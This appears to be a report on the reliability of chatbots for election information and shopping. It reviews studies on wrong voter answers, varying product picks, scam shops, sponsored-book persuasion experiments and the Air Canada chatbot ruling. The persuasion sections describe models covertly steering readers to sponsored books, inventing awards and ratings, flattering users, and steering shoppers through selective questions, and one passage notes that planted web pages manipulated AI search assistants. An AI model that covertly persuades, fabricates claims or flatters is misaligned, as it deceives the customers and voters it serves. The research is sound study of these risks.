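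*ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that The Washington Post reviewed 3,000 voter guides written by chatbots. One guide for Missouri included a Senate seat that was not up for election. When given an exact address, the chatbots failed to find its congressional district 48% of the time, and 22% of the districts they named were wrong. The article calls 48% an error rate, but that figure counts missing answers, not wrong ones. Out of every 100 attempts, about 48 produced no district, 11 the wrong one and 41 the right one.

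The highest figure comes from a Forum AI study described in Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The study found a factual error in nearly 36% of answers about elections, and 90% failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources.

| Test | What counted against an answer | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| States United, early 2026 | A factual error | 0% |
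| Gardner, October | An error that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
| Wilkins on The Washington Post | The wrong congressional district | About 11% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | Outdated or inaccurate | 12% |
| Gardner, October | Outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, Spanish | Outdated or inaccurate | 18% |
| de la Fuente and colleagues, English | Outdated, inaccurate or incomplete | 29% |
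| Bloomberg Government on Forum AI | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Bloomberg Government on Forum AI | A failure on accuracy, bias or sources | 90% |

The studies' failure rates differ in large part because each group defined failure differently. In the ISD study, 12% of the English answers failed, or 29% if incomplete answers count as failures. Longer answers are also more likely to fail when a single error is enough, because each added fact could be wrong.

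The questions differed too. An election date has one short answer that appears on thousands of pages. De la Fuente and colleagues chose states with recent changes, lawsuits or past controversies, and they warn that their figures do not estimate nationwide accuracy. They asked each question only once, so small gaps between models mean little.

### Look-up tools and fixed referrals

A rule-based system can easily find the district for an address by looking it up in a table that officials maintain. Officials can check the table line by line and correct any wrong entry.

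The tool answers only the questions its makers planned for. A voter who has moved within Ohio and missed the deadline for changing their address can't learn from a table of polling places whether they can still vote, and where. The chatbots answered this question, but 7 of their 12 answers in the ISD study were outdated or inaccurate. An election official on the telephone would be a better source than the tool or the chatbots.

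When users ask Claude about elections, Anthropic's app displays a banner that links to TurboVote, a voter information service run by the nonprofit Democracy Works. People wrote the banner, and Anthropic can check its wording and link before users see it. As States United points out, the banner works even when the generated answer is wrong. But it doesn't remove the wrong answer, and a voter satisfied with that answer may never click the link.

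Referrals are less reliable when they are left to the model. ChatGPT mentioned a state election website in 88.2% of its answers about the nearest polling place but in only 33.6% of its answers to other questions. In January 2024 OpenAI had promised to direct people with election questions to CanIVote.org, but none of the GPT-4 answers collected for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* mentioned the site.

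OpenAI has since combined the two kinds of program. By October 20, 2026, ChatGPT was showing registration rules, deadlines and voting locations from Democracy Works, which compiles them with state and local officials, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026). The answers also link to official sources. These data should prevent many outdated answers, though a model that rewords them could still leave out an exception. The ISD study came too early to measure the effect.

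### Accidental errors and deliberate disinformation

Disinformation is false information that someone spreads to deceive. Nobody at Meta intended to give voters the wrong date, November 4, so the error was not disinformation. A campaign worker who knowingly sent that date to an opponent's supporters would be spreading disinformation, even though it would affect a voter who believed it in the same way.

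Companies can act against a person who spreads disinformation. OpenAI forbids people to use its products to interfere with elections or discourage voting, and it can close the accounts of those who do. When a chatbot's error is accidental, there is no user to ban, so the company has to find the mistake and correct the data or the model.

The models handled well-known false claims much better than ordinary rules. In the ISD study, they rejected the claim behind a leading question 91% of the time in English and 89% in Spanish, and endorsed it 1% to 2% of the time. Journalists had already refuted many of these claims in print, which gave the models plenty of text to draw on. The models did worse on less specific subjects. Five of the six failed to refute a claim about collecting other people's ballots in North Carolina.

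A chatbot can also pass on someone else's deception. NPR reported that campaigns and influence operations write material in the hope that chatbots will repeat it. De la Fuente and colleagues found no sign of successful manipulation in the sources the models cited. The false information in the Post's voter guides usually came from other AI-generated websites, and some of those sites' owners may not have checked what they published.

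### Whether anyone failed to vote

These tests measured chatbots' answers and did not follow voters, and none identified a person who failed to vote because of a chatbot. Such cases would be hard to find because an election office can count late ballots but has no record of where each voter got the deadline. The voter may also never learn that the ballot was late.

The number of people at risk is also uncertain. In an October Pew Research Center survey cited by Wilkins, 8% of US voters said they had used a chatbot to look up election information. Multiplying that by the 5.9% of answers that could mislead gives about one voter in 200, but this is not an estimate of lost votes. Many of the 8% may have asked only about candidates, and others will have checked the answer or already known the rule. But some people ask several questions, and people who read an AI summary above their search results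 may not count that as using a chatbot.

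## Product recommendations that change with each request

Shoppers can't check a chatbot's answer to a question like "best budget monitor" against an official source, as the election testers could, because several monitors may be equally good. A chatbot can therefore recommend a different one each time without being wrong. A team led from Maastricht University in the Netherlands measured how much chatbots' product recommendations change from one request to the next, and how confidently the chatbots word them.

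### The same shopping question, three times

Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) took the questions for *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* from two public collections of real conversations with language models. They kept 117 requests for physical products, typically eight words long, and left the spelling unchanged. They excluded requests that gave a price, a place or a year, named a particular product, or set more than one condition.

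In September 2026 they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search each question three times. Google Search shows an AI-written summary, called an AI Overview, above some of its results. They also sent every question to the developer interfaces of ChatGPT and Gemini. Repeats were usually about two hours apart. The researchers stayed logged out and started each chatbot session afresh so that the chatbots couldn't use past conversations.

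To compare two answers, they divided the number of products that appear in both by the number of different products in the two answers together. For answers $A$ and $B$, this overlap is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

The overlap between two answers is 1 if they recommend exactly the same products and 0 if they have none in common. Suppose a customer asks twice for running shoes. The first answer recommends the Nike Pegasus, the Brooks Ghost and the Asics Novablast, and the second recommends the Brooks Ghost, the Hoka Clifton and the Saucony Ride. The answers share one shoe out of five, so the overlap is 0.2. If the second answer had listed "Ghost" without the brand, it would have counted as a sixth shoe, and the overlap would have been 0. The researchers did not merge such names, so the true overlaps are higher than those reported.

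The percentages on wording in the table cover only answers that recommended a product or brand.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average product overlap between repeats | 0.178 | 0.287 | 0.421 |
| States a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Calls a product the best, overall or in a category | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Asks the user a clarifying question | 82% | 94% | 97% |

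With two lists of five products, an overlap of 0.178 would mean one or two products in common, and 0.421 would mean about three. Two lists from ChatGPT differed about as much as a ChatGPT list and an AI Overview did. If ChatGPT varies its product names more than Google's systems do, that could explain part of the gap between the systems.

Another test found similar variation. When the marketing agency Fractl asked AI tools the same question twice, roughly half of the suggested brands changed, according to ConsumerAffairs (2026). If the two lists were the same length, about a third (0.33) of all the brands named appeared on both.

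Sampling and small numerical differences explain some of the variation, but these chatbots also search the web, and search results can change within two hours. The audit can't separate these causes. Its questions were also open-ended, and a customer who gave a budget, a size and a purpose would probably see less variation.

The results come from one country and one month, and the questions were mostly in English and asked by people with an above-average interest in technology. Google showed a usable AI Overview in only 134 of 351 searches. An AI model extracted the product names and classified the wording, though its labels agreed fairly well with human labels on the samples the researchers checked.

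### "My pick"

When someone asked which phone has the best camera, an AI Overview answered that the Oppo Find X9 Ultra "is widely rated" the best. ChatGPT wrote "my pick right now is" and named the iPhone 17 Pro Max. Both phones are sensible answers, but "my pick" suggests that someone has compared the options and found one better for this buyer.

Suppose five pairs of shoes suit a customer equally well, and a chatbot picks each of them in a fifth of its answers. Each recommendation is reasonable, but a customer who reads "my pick" next to a €180 pair may buy it instead of the €110 pair, believing there is a reason to pay €70 more. Asked the same question an hour later, the chatbot could have recommended the cheaper pair just as confidently. Most customers ask only once, so they never find out that the other pairs would have suited them equally well. It would have been more honest and more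 useful for the chatbot to say, "These five would all suit you, and the cheapest costs €110."

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues did not test whether shoppers act on ChatGPT's picks, but they cite earlier studies in which human-like assistants increased people's trust and intention to buy. ChatGPT asked a clarifying question in 82% of its recommendations, which makes a pick look more provisional.

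The audit also doesn't show how often the top recommendation changed, because the overlap counts every product in an answer. A chatbot could keep the same top recommendation and vary only the alternatives. The strength of the wording did vary. For 27% to 40% of the questions, depending on the system, the chatbot called a product the best in some of its three answers but not in others.

### When variety helps

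Some variety is good for buyers and sellers. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, and if it recommended the same running shoe to all of them, one manufacturer could take much of the market only because its shoe had a tiny lead in the model's scores. Varying the answer among equally good shoes gives smaller brands a chance to be recommended. A customer who asks three times also sees more options.

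This defence works best if it doesn't matter which good products appear together. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*, present an economic model in which it does matter. Buyers in the model pay too much attention to either price or quality, whichever stands out more in the comparison. Suppose three pairs of shoes have these prices, and a customer would value them as follows:

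| | Worth to the customer | Price | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe A | €200 | €120 | €80 |
| Shoe B | €170 | €95 | €75 |
| Shoe C | €90 | €60 | €30 |

Suppose shoe A is the best buy of three. If an assistant shows it next to shoe C, A costs €60 more but is worth €110 more to the customer, so its quality stands out and the customer buys it. If the assistant shows it next to shoe B instead, A costs €25 more and is worth only €30 more, so its price stands out. The customer may then buy B and end up €5 worse off. Guo and colleagues show that an assistant can rank every product correctly and still leave some buyers worse off in this way, even while buyers as a group gain. Their assistant does not choose at random, but a chatbot that randomly swapped C for B would have the same effect on this customer. The result is theoretical, and nobody has measured how often this happens to ChatGPT's users.

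Varied answers are a problem when they disagree about facts, such as a television's screen size, because at least one must be wrong. The News International's *Can you trust AI chatbots with your holiday shopping?* (2026) reports that the startup Product.ai put 220 shopping questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, five times each. It found repeatable factual conflicts on 86% of the questions, including disagreements over prices and specifications. Product.ai's business is checking product claims, so it benefits from a high figure, and collecting at least 20 answers to every question gave many chances for a conflict.

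### What an auditor learns from one answer

The websites that chatbots show as sources vary even more than the products. For the same question in the same round, ChatGPT and Gemini had on average only 5.4% of their websites in common, and in 76.7% of comparisons they had none. The websites also changed when the same system was asked again, with an average overlap of 26.0% for ChatGPT, 29.8% for Gemini and 45.9% for AI Overviews. ChatGPT showed an average of 2.65 different websites per question after one request and 5.56 after three. An auditor who saved only one answer would have missed about half of the websites that appeared across three, and would probably have found more with further requests.

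Auditors often prefer developer interfaces, where they can choose the model and fix its settings. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues sent each question to the consumer version and then, within a fraction of a second, to the developer interface. On average, the two versions had 12.0% of their websites in common for ChatGPT and 14.8% for Gemini. Repeats of the consumer version had 26.0% and 29.8% in common, respectively, so switching to the developer interface cut the overlap by about half. ChatGPT's developer interface showed manufacturers such as Nvidia and Asus more often than the consumer version did, and review sites such as TechRadar less often.

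The researchers can't say why the two versions differ. ChatGPT doesn't show logged-out users which model is answering, so the researchers had to guess which one to use in the developer interface. Their result gives some support to Anthropic's complaint that election testers had reached Claude through its developer interface. But the audit left out Claude and compared sources rather than accuracy.

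EU rules now require independent audits of ChatGPT, and a single screenshot would be of little use in one. Suppose ChatGPT picks a certain shoe brand in 20% of its answers, and an auditor suspects that the share rises to 25% once the brand starts to advertise. To have an 80% chance of detecting this rise at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about

$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.20 \times 0.80 + 0.25 \times 0.75}{(0.25-0.20)^2} \approx 1{,}090$$

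answers from before the advertising and as many from after it. Nobody can collect the earlier answers once the advertising has begun, so the auditor would have to start before having any reason for suspicion. Even a clear rise would not prove that the advertising caused it, since the brand might have received good reviews in the same months.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

This problem has become more pressing because advertising spread quickly through ChatGPT in 2026. OpenAI launched ads in February. By the end of August, they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). The company extended them to 31 European markets that month, MediaPost's *OpenAI Expands Advertising Pilot In 31 European Markets* (2026) reported. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, published on October 21, puts the total at 89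 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers.

Ads are most likely to appear when users ask for product recommendations. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite a study that found ads in 10% to 14% of sessions with such requests.

OpenAI says its ads are clearly labelled, appear separately from the answer and do not influence it, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Google can place ads inside AI Overviews in some markets, and Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads. The Maastricht audit did not test whether answers favour advertisers, and its results are not evidence that they do. But the recommendations change so much from one request to the next that outsiders would struggle to notice a small bias towards advertisers.

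In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents, described in its *Reimagining advertising with AI*. A user who clicks on an ad can chat with an agent that a business sponsors. These users have at least chosen to click, unlike users of a chatbot that a company has secretly instructed to promote its products.

### Chatbots that recommend fake shops

A chatbot can recommend a good product and then send the buyer to a fraudulent shop. In September 2026, the company Podqi asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy 151 brands, including Lululemon and Birkenstock. The Verge reported the results in November. According to the summary in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026), risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's.

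Podqi sells counterfeit protection to brands, so it has a commercial interest in alarming figures, and it counted broadly. According to Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, the risky sites included abandoned web addresses, which do no harm unless a fraudster takes them over. Podqi also counted answers that warned the user about the site. But only 9% of the answers with a risky site gave a warning, while 57% recommended the site as a place to shop. Those recommendations made up about 5% of all 6,795 answers.

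The rate rose to 16% for questions about international delivery and regional websites. The chatbots sometimes made up a regional shop for a brand that had none. Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that the site's goods were authentic.

Podqi used prepared questions and did not follow shoppers, so nobody knows how many people visited these sites or lost money. The share of answers with risky sites fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds of testing in the same month. Google and OpenAI said they were still improving their protection against deceptive sites. Perplexity pointed to its good results in independent tests and conceded that no service is perfectly accurate.

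Fraudsters can also try to get their sites into these recommendations. Futurism reports that fake copies of the website of Russell & Bromley, a British shoe brand, appeared in ChatGPT's answers. It also mentions a BBC journalist who got ChatGPT to tell other people that he was a champion hot-dog eater, just by writing a blog post that said so.

Repeating a request is a poor way to check whether a recommended shop exists, because an AI model can give the same false answer each time. In Fractl's test, AI models recommended a nonexistent company in up to 100% of runs.

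### A ranking that anyone can recompute

Suppose a price-comparison site ranks shops by the price of a shoe plus delivery, and publishes this formula. One shop charges €89 plus €6 for delivery, and another charges €92 with free delivery. The site lists the €92 offer first because the other comes to €95. Two customers who search at the same moment see the same order, and either can check it by adding up the prices. The order changes only when a price or the stock changes. An auditor can check with one search whether the site followed its formula, and a fake shop can appear only if someone has added it to the site's list.

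The formula can still be bad. If it ignored delivery, the first shop would win, and every seller would have a reason to move part of the price into the delivery charge. A site could also give extra weight to shops that pay it a higher commission, which would steer every customer the same way, whereas a chatbot's random choices favour no particular shop. But anyone who read the published formula would see that commission counts in it.

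The site doesn't help a nurse who stands twelve hours a day and doesn't know what kind of shoe to look for. A chatbot could suggest suitable models and leave the ranking of shops to the formula, but it might suggest different models the next time the nurse asked.

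## Chatbots told to sell: the sponsored book experiments

A price-comparison site that wants to favour the shops that pay it most has to put the commission into its formula. A company that sells through a language model can instead write in the system prompt that the model should promote certain products, without specifying how. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how well this works on people choosing a book.

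### Five versions of one bookshop

In January and February 2026, the Princeton researchers asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the United States to pick a book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The readers expected to receive the book they picked. A fifth of the books they saw counted as sponsored. The researchers chose the sponsored books at random, so these were on average no better or worse than the others, and a reader under no influence would pick one about 20% of the time.

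Each reader used one of five versions of the shop:

- In the search version, a results page listed the sponsored books first.
- In the placement version, a chatbot showed five books at a time, with the sponsored one first and the catalogue's own description under each.
- In the persuasion version, the chatbot had instructions to steer readers to the sponsored book and never mention the sponsorship.
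- In the labelled version, the chatbot also tried to persuade, but a warning told readers that it would promote some books, and those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
- In the subtle version, the chatbot had instructions to persuade readers without making them suspicious.

Each chatbot ran on one of five models, assigned at random: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and two Chinese models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B. Afterwards, the researchers asked readers whether they had noticed any bias and which books the chatbot had favoured. The fourth column of the table gives the share of the books a reader named that were sponsored. Readers who noticed no bias were scored as zero.

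| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Accuracy in naming the sponsored books | Change in readers keeping their book after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Placement | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% | −5.2 points |
| Labelled | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Subtle | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% | −5.2 points |

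Listing a book first had little effect on readers' choices, in the search results or in the chat. Compared with the placement version, the instruction to persuade changed the choice of about 34% of readers. Fewer than a quarter of readers noticed any bias, and those who did could usually say which books the chatbot had pushed.

The last column comes from a test of how much readers valued the book they had chosen. They could keep it or take a dollar instead, and between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant difference between the versions. All the readers then learned which books were sponsored and decided again. In the three versions with persuasion, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points, or roughly a seventh.

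Salvi and colleagues conclude that the persuasion produced real conviction, since readers kept their books as often as readers who had not been persuaded. That conviction was not very strong. The books cost $7.40 on average, and 62% of the readers in the persuasion version gave theirs up for a dollar. None of them was spending their own money, and a bad choice would only have left them with a book they didn't enjoy. People may compare more carefully when they buy a laptop or a pension. On the other hand, a real advertiser would match products to customers, while the chatbots in this experiment had to sell a book picked at random.

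### What the models wrote

The system prompt for the persuasion version instructed the model to write descriptions that made sponsored books "significantly more attractive" and to choose the most effective way of doing so. The prompt included no sales arguments. The model then wrote a new description of each book for each reader, and nobody checked the text before the reader saw it.

After the experiment, the researchers sorted the persuasion techniques into eleven kinds and had three AI models look for them in 1,207 conversations. The table shows the most common kinds in the persuasion version, with examples from the researchers' coding guide.

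| Technique | Example | How much more often the model used it |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional language | "An absolute masterpiece" | 96 points more for sponsored books |
| Links to the reader's own tastes | "right up your alley" | 65 points more for sponsored books |
| Praise that nobody could check in the catalogue | "Critics consider this a must-read" | 43 points more for sponsored books |
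| Popularity as a reason to read | "a beloved modern classic" | 33 points more for sponsored books |
| Caveats and warnings | "it's not for everyone" | 55 points more for the other books |
| Flat, minimal description | "A collection of cosmic horror short stories" | 42 points more for the other books |

Playing down the other books seems to have worked better than praising the sponsored one. Conversations in which the model hedged about the alternatives, or barely described them, were the most likely to end with the reader choosing a sponsored book. This is only a correlation, because the model picked its techniques during the conversation and may have used more of them on readers who were already interested.

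The models also made some claims that the catalogue showed to be false, such as an inflated rating or an invented award. These false claims were 3 points more common for sponsored books. The prompt contained no instructions for or against lying, so a shop that used it could publish false advertising that none of its staff had written or read.

In the subtle version, the prompt asked for descriptions of similar length. The models only partly followed this instruction. They wrote 29 more words about sponsored books than about the others, compared with 67 more in the persuasion version.

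The prompt told the models that readers had consented to deception as part of a study, which may have made the models more willing to deceive. A real shop could not truthfully write this. The labelled version left the line out, and the models used almost the same techniques, but in that version they had nothing to hide. Whether they would promote books secretly without being told that readers had consented remains untested.

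### How much of this was unpredictable

In this scenario, the chatbot steers customers because the company wants it to, not because of an accident of training. All five models raised the share of sponsored choices. That share ranged from 47.6% with GPT-5.2 to 67.9% with Claude Opus 4.5, but with only about 80 readers per model, the differences between models were not statistically significant. A company could easily have predicted that the instruction would sell more sponsored books, but not which readers would see an invented award.

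A rule-based shop can also push products. Its staff could write glowing descriptions of the sponsored books and dull ones of the rest, and a lawyer could read them all before the shop opened. The experiment did not test a shop like this, so its results don't show how much of the jump from 27% to 61% required a language model.

Research on political persuasion offers a partial answer. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports experiments in which 19 language models tried to change the opinions of 76,977 people in Britain on 707 political issues. In two comparisons, a conversation was 41% and 52% more persuasive than a fixed 200-word text written by the same model. The fixed text, which someone could have checked beforehand, therefore achieved about two thirds of the conversation's effect.

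### More persuasive and less accurate

The researchers also had an AI model with web search score the accuracy of 466,769 factual claims from these conversations. It rated 81% of them as accurate, and its scores agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

The share of accurate claims fell when the researchers made the models more persuasive. Their most effective prompt, which told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a prompt that only told the model to be as persuasive as it could. With the facts prompt, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. With other prompts it made fewer than 10, of which 78% were accurate. The facts prompt therefore led to nine or ten inaccurate claims per conversation, instead of about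 two.

Training had a similar effect. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, regardless of whether the reply was true. The chatbot then drafted at least 12 replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to shift opinion most. For two open Llama models, this raised the effect on opinions by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

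The models made false claims without being told to, and these claims do not seem to have made them more persuasive. When the researchers told one Llama model to use made-up information, its accuracy fell by another 2.5 points, but it became no more persuasive. Across the study, conversations with more claims changed more minds, and false claims had no extra effect. A likely explanation is that a model prompted to supply many facts runs out of those it can reproduce reliably and makes up plausible ones, as it does with birthdays.

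A company might be able to train a chatbot to be persuasive and keep it truthful, but the researchers have not shown a method that improves both. In one test, they trained models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations, which raised the models' accuracy by 4.9 points but did not make them more persuasive.

Tailoring the argument to the person added less than half a point in the political study, but personal appeals were associated with more sponsored choices in the book experiment. This may be because people's tastes are a much better reason to choose a book than to change their minds about housing policy.

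### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to discuss politics with a chatbot, which few people choose to do for long. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion in more ordinary use. They built their own chatbot and gave it to 3,160 registered voters in three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began.

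For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. A third group received no persuasion. The hidden arguments shifted support for a proposal to pay everyone $1,500 a month by about 1 percentage point, which is too little to distinguish from zero, while the single open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On a finer three-question scale, the hidden arguments had a small but detectable effect, about a tenth as large as the open conversation's.

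One reason is that the chatbot seldom had an opportunity to bring up basic income. It did so in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never saw an argument. When it raised the subject, it typically wrote 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among people who had received an argument, views changed only about a fifth as much as in the open conversation. Part of that gap comes from timing, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards.

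Velez and colleagues tested the prompt on other people and replayed participants' earlier conversations to see how often the model would bring up basic income. They predicted that almost everyone in the group would see an argument about it, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added suggested topics and an economics news story to the chatbot to give it more chances to raise the subject. Chatbots told to argue for basic income also mentioned it more often, in an average of 3.0 conversations per person, compared with 1.8 for those told to argue against it. Someone who instructs a model to manipulate people may therefore misjudge how often it will do so.

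Users partly noticed. They rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than other participants did, and were less willing to keep using it after the study. A company that did this could lose customers, though these users sent about as many messages during the eight weeks as everyone else.

The political result is less reassuring for shoppers than for voters. Someone who asks a chatbot for a book has already raised the subject, so every such conversation is a chance to sell. The persuasion also has to last only until the customer clicks. The political result applies better to a chatbot that brings up a shoe brand in a conversation about back pain.

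### Three routes to manipulation

A chatbot can push a product without instructions from the company that runs it. In April 2025, ChatGPT learned to flatter users partly from their ratings, and a model trained on sales figures could learn to mislead customers in the same way.

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) simulated sales competition using two small models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family. The models were told to stay truthful, and each wrote pairs of sales pitches for products listed on Amazon. Twenty simulated customers, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between the pitches in each pair, and the researchers trained each model to imitate its winning pitches. Another AI model then compared pitches for new products with the original product descriptions.

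After this training, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43% for Qwen (from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15) and from 2.28% to 2.41% for Llama. The figures fit poorly with the paper's title, which suggests that the models increased sales through dishonesty. Llama's new pitches beat its old ones in 56% of contests with hardly any increase in misrepresentation, while Qwen's won only 50.1% despite a larger increase. As in the political study, the falsehoods look more like a by-product than a cause of success.

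Outsiders can also plant the manipulation, because many chatbots read web pages before they recommend a product, and sellers control what their own pages contain. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes earlier research in which specially written pages made AI search assistants promote one seller's products and discredit its rivals. When many sellers did this, the assistants recommended all of their products less often than if none had tried. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested product texts with invented clinical trials and fake endorsements by dermatologists. It distinguishes these from real certificates, which are ordinary marketing, and from vague phrases such as "clinically proven", which are a grey area.

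A customer who reads that a face cream is "clinically proven" cannot tell how the phrase got there. The remedy depends on its origin, which an investigator with access to the company's records can determine.

| Route | Who wanted the effect | Where to look | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The company that runs the chatbot | The system prompt | Delete the instruction |
| Rewards | Possibly nobody | Reward signals and training examples | Change the rewards and retrain |
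| Planted text | An outside seller | The web pages the chatbot read | Exclude or distrust those pages |

The routes can overlap. In the book experiment, the researchers told the models to persuade users, but the models made up the awards on their own. When companion apps try to keep users from leaving after they say goodbye, outsiders do not know which route is responsible.

### Steering with a question

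A company can give a chatbot an instruction that leaves no trace in the recommendation. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) examines shopping assistants that ask a question before recommending anything, as ChatGPT often does.

One of Li's examples has two pairs of headphones. Pair B is more comfortable, pair A is much better on another feature, and both have the same battery life. An assistant that wants to sell pair B asks, "Which matters more, wearing comfort or battery life?" It leaves out the feature on which A wins. Li gives each simulated shopper a set of weights that add up to 100% and calculates how much each pair is worth to them:

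$$\text{value} = \sum_j w_j \frac{v_j}{10} - \frac{\text{extra cost over the cheaper pair}}{400}$$

Here $w_j$ is the shopper's weight on feature $j$, and $v_j$ is the product's score on it out of 10. Pair A scores 4 for comfort, 6 for battery life and 9 on the omitted feature. Pair B scores 10, 6 and 4, and costs 11 more.

| | Weight on comfort | Weight on battery life | Weight on the omitted feature | Value of A | Value of B |
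|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shopper | 22% | 10% | 68% | 0.760 | 0.525 |
| Second shopper | 68% | 10% | 22% | 0.530 | 0.801 |

Both shoppers truthfully answer "wearing comfort", and both get a recommendation for pair B. It suits the second shopper, but the first would have been much better off with A.

Li tested this on 40 cases. The same model asked the question and then, in a separate step, made the recommendation without being told which product was sponsored. After neutral questions, it recommended the sponsored product in 40% of cases. When it was told to leave the rival's best feature out of the question, the share rose to 70%. The instruction made 12 recommendations worse and none better. An AI judge examined 20 of these conversations and found every recommendation consistent with the shopper's answer, so an auditor who checks only the final advice would miss the steering. The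 judge did identify the missing feature when asked whether the question had covered the main trade-off.

The shoppers were simulated, each case had only two products, and the harmful instruction was very explicit. A milder instruction, which told the model that the platform would benefit from one of the products but that the model should stay helpful, changed no recommendations.

### Whether labels protect buyers

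Labels, the usual remedy for hidden advertising, helped little in the book experiment. Participants chose sponsored books 5.7 percentage points less often with the label and warning than without, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The margin of error runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4. The two groups also took part about two weeks apart, which makes the comparison less exact. The label and warning may still have helped, but even with them, participants chose sponsored books far more often than they did with the chatbot that merely listed those books first.

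A "Sponsored" label identifies the paid product but does not show which sentences are sales talk. Much of the persuasion was in the descriptions of the other books, which had no label. A reader who distrusts all the labeled text may still believe a warning that a rival book is slow. In some conversations, the models presented sponsorship as a sign of quality.

Salvi and colleagues suggest separating recommendations from commercial goals, or having independent experts inspect system prompts. If OpenAI keeps its promise that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers, ordinary ads in ChatGPT resemble the placement version of the bookshop more than the persuasion version. Subscribers to the more expensive plans see no ads, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

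The Sponsored Agents that OpenAI is testing are closer to the labelled version, because users know they have clicked on an ad. In the bookshop, more than half of the readers who had that kind of warning still chose a sponsored book.

Customers can counter the effect of sponsorship by asking for a table. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested 12 models that had reasons to recommend sponsored products, and a user request of about thirty tokens removed the effect in every model. A table gives each product the same columns, which leaves less room to praise one and neglect the others. But the customer has to think of asking, and according to the paper, this remedy does not apply to harmful sponsored products.

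## Air Canada's chatbot and legal responsibility for outputs nobody wrote

A customer who has lost money because of a chatbot's false answer needs someone to repay it. Courts have long dealt with false statements that an employee made or a company printed, but when a language model produces the statement, nobody at the company wrote it or knew that a customer would read it.

### A refund the airline did not offer

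The best-known decision on this problem is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, which settles small claims in British Columbia. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022, and Moffatt visited Air Canada's website the same day to find a flight from Vancouver. The airline sells cheaper tickets, called bereavement fares, to people who travel because of a death in the family. Its chatbot told Moffatt that people who had "already travelled" could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page where Air Canada said it did not accept applications after the trip.

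Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied within a week and exchanged emails with the airline for months. In February 2023 an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still did not pay.

Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about how its chatbot worked, so the decision does not establish whether the chatbot was generative. Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a person may well have written the false sentence in advance. Many accounts, including Rane's *The Foreseeability Paradox*, a legal article on harm from AI, nevertheless treat this as a case of AI inventing a policy.

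### How the tribunal decided

To prove negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, interpreted this, in his own words, as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the website and that Air Canada was responsible for everything on it. He also saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another.

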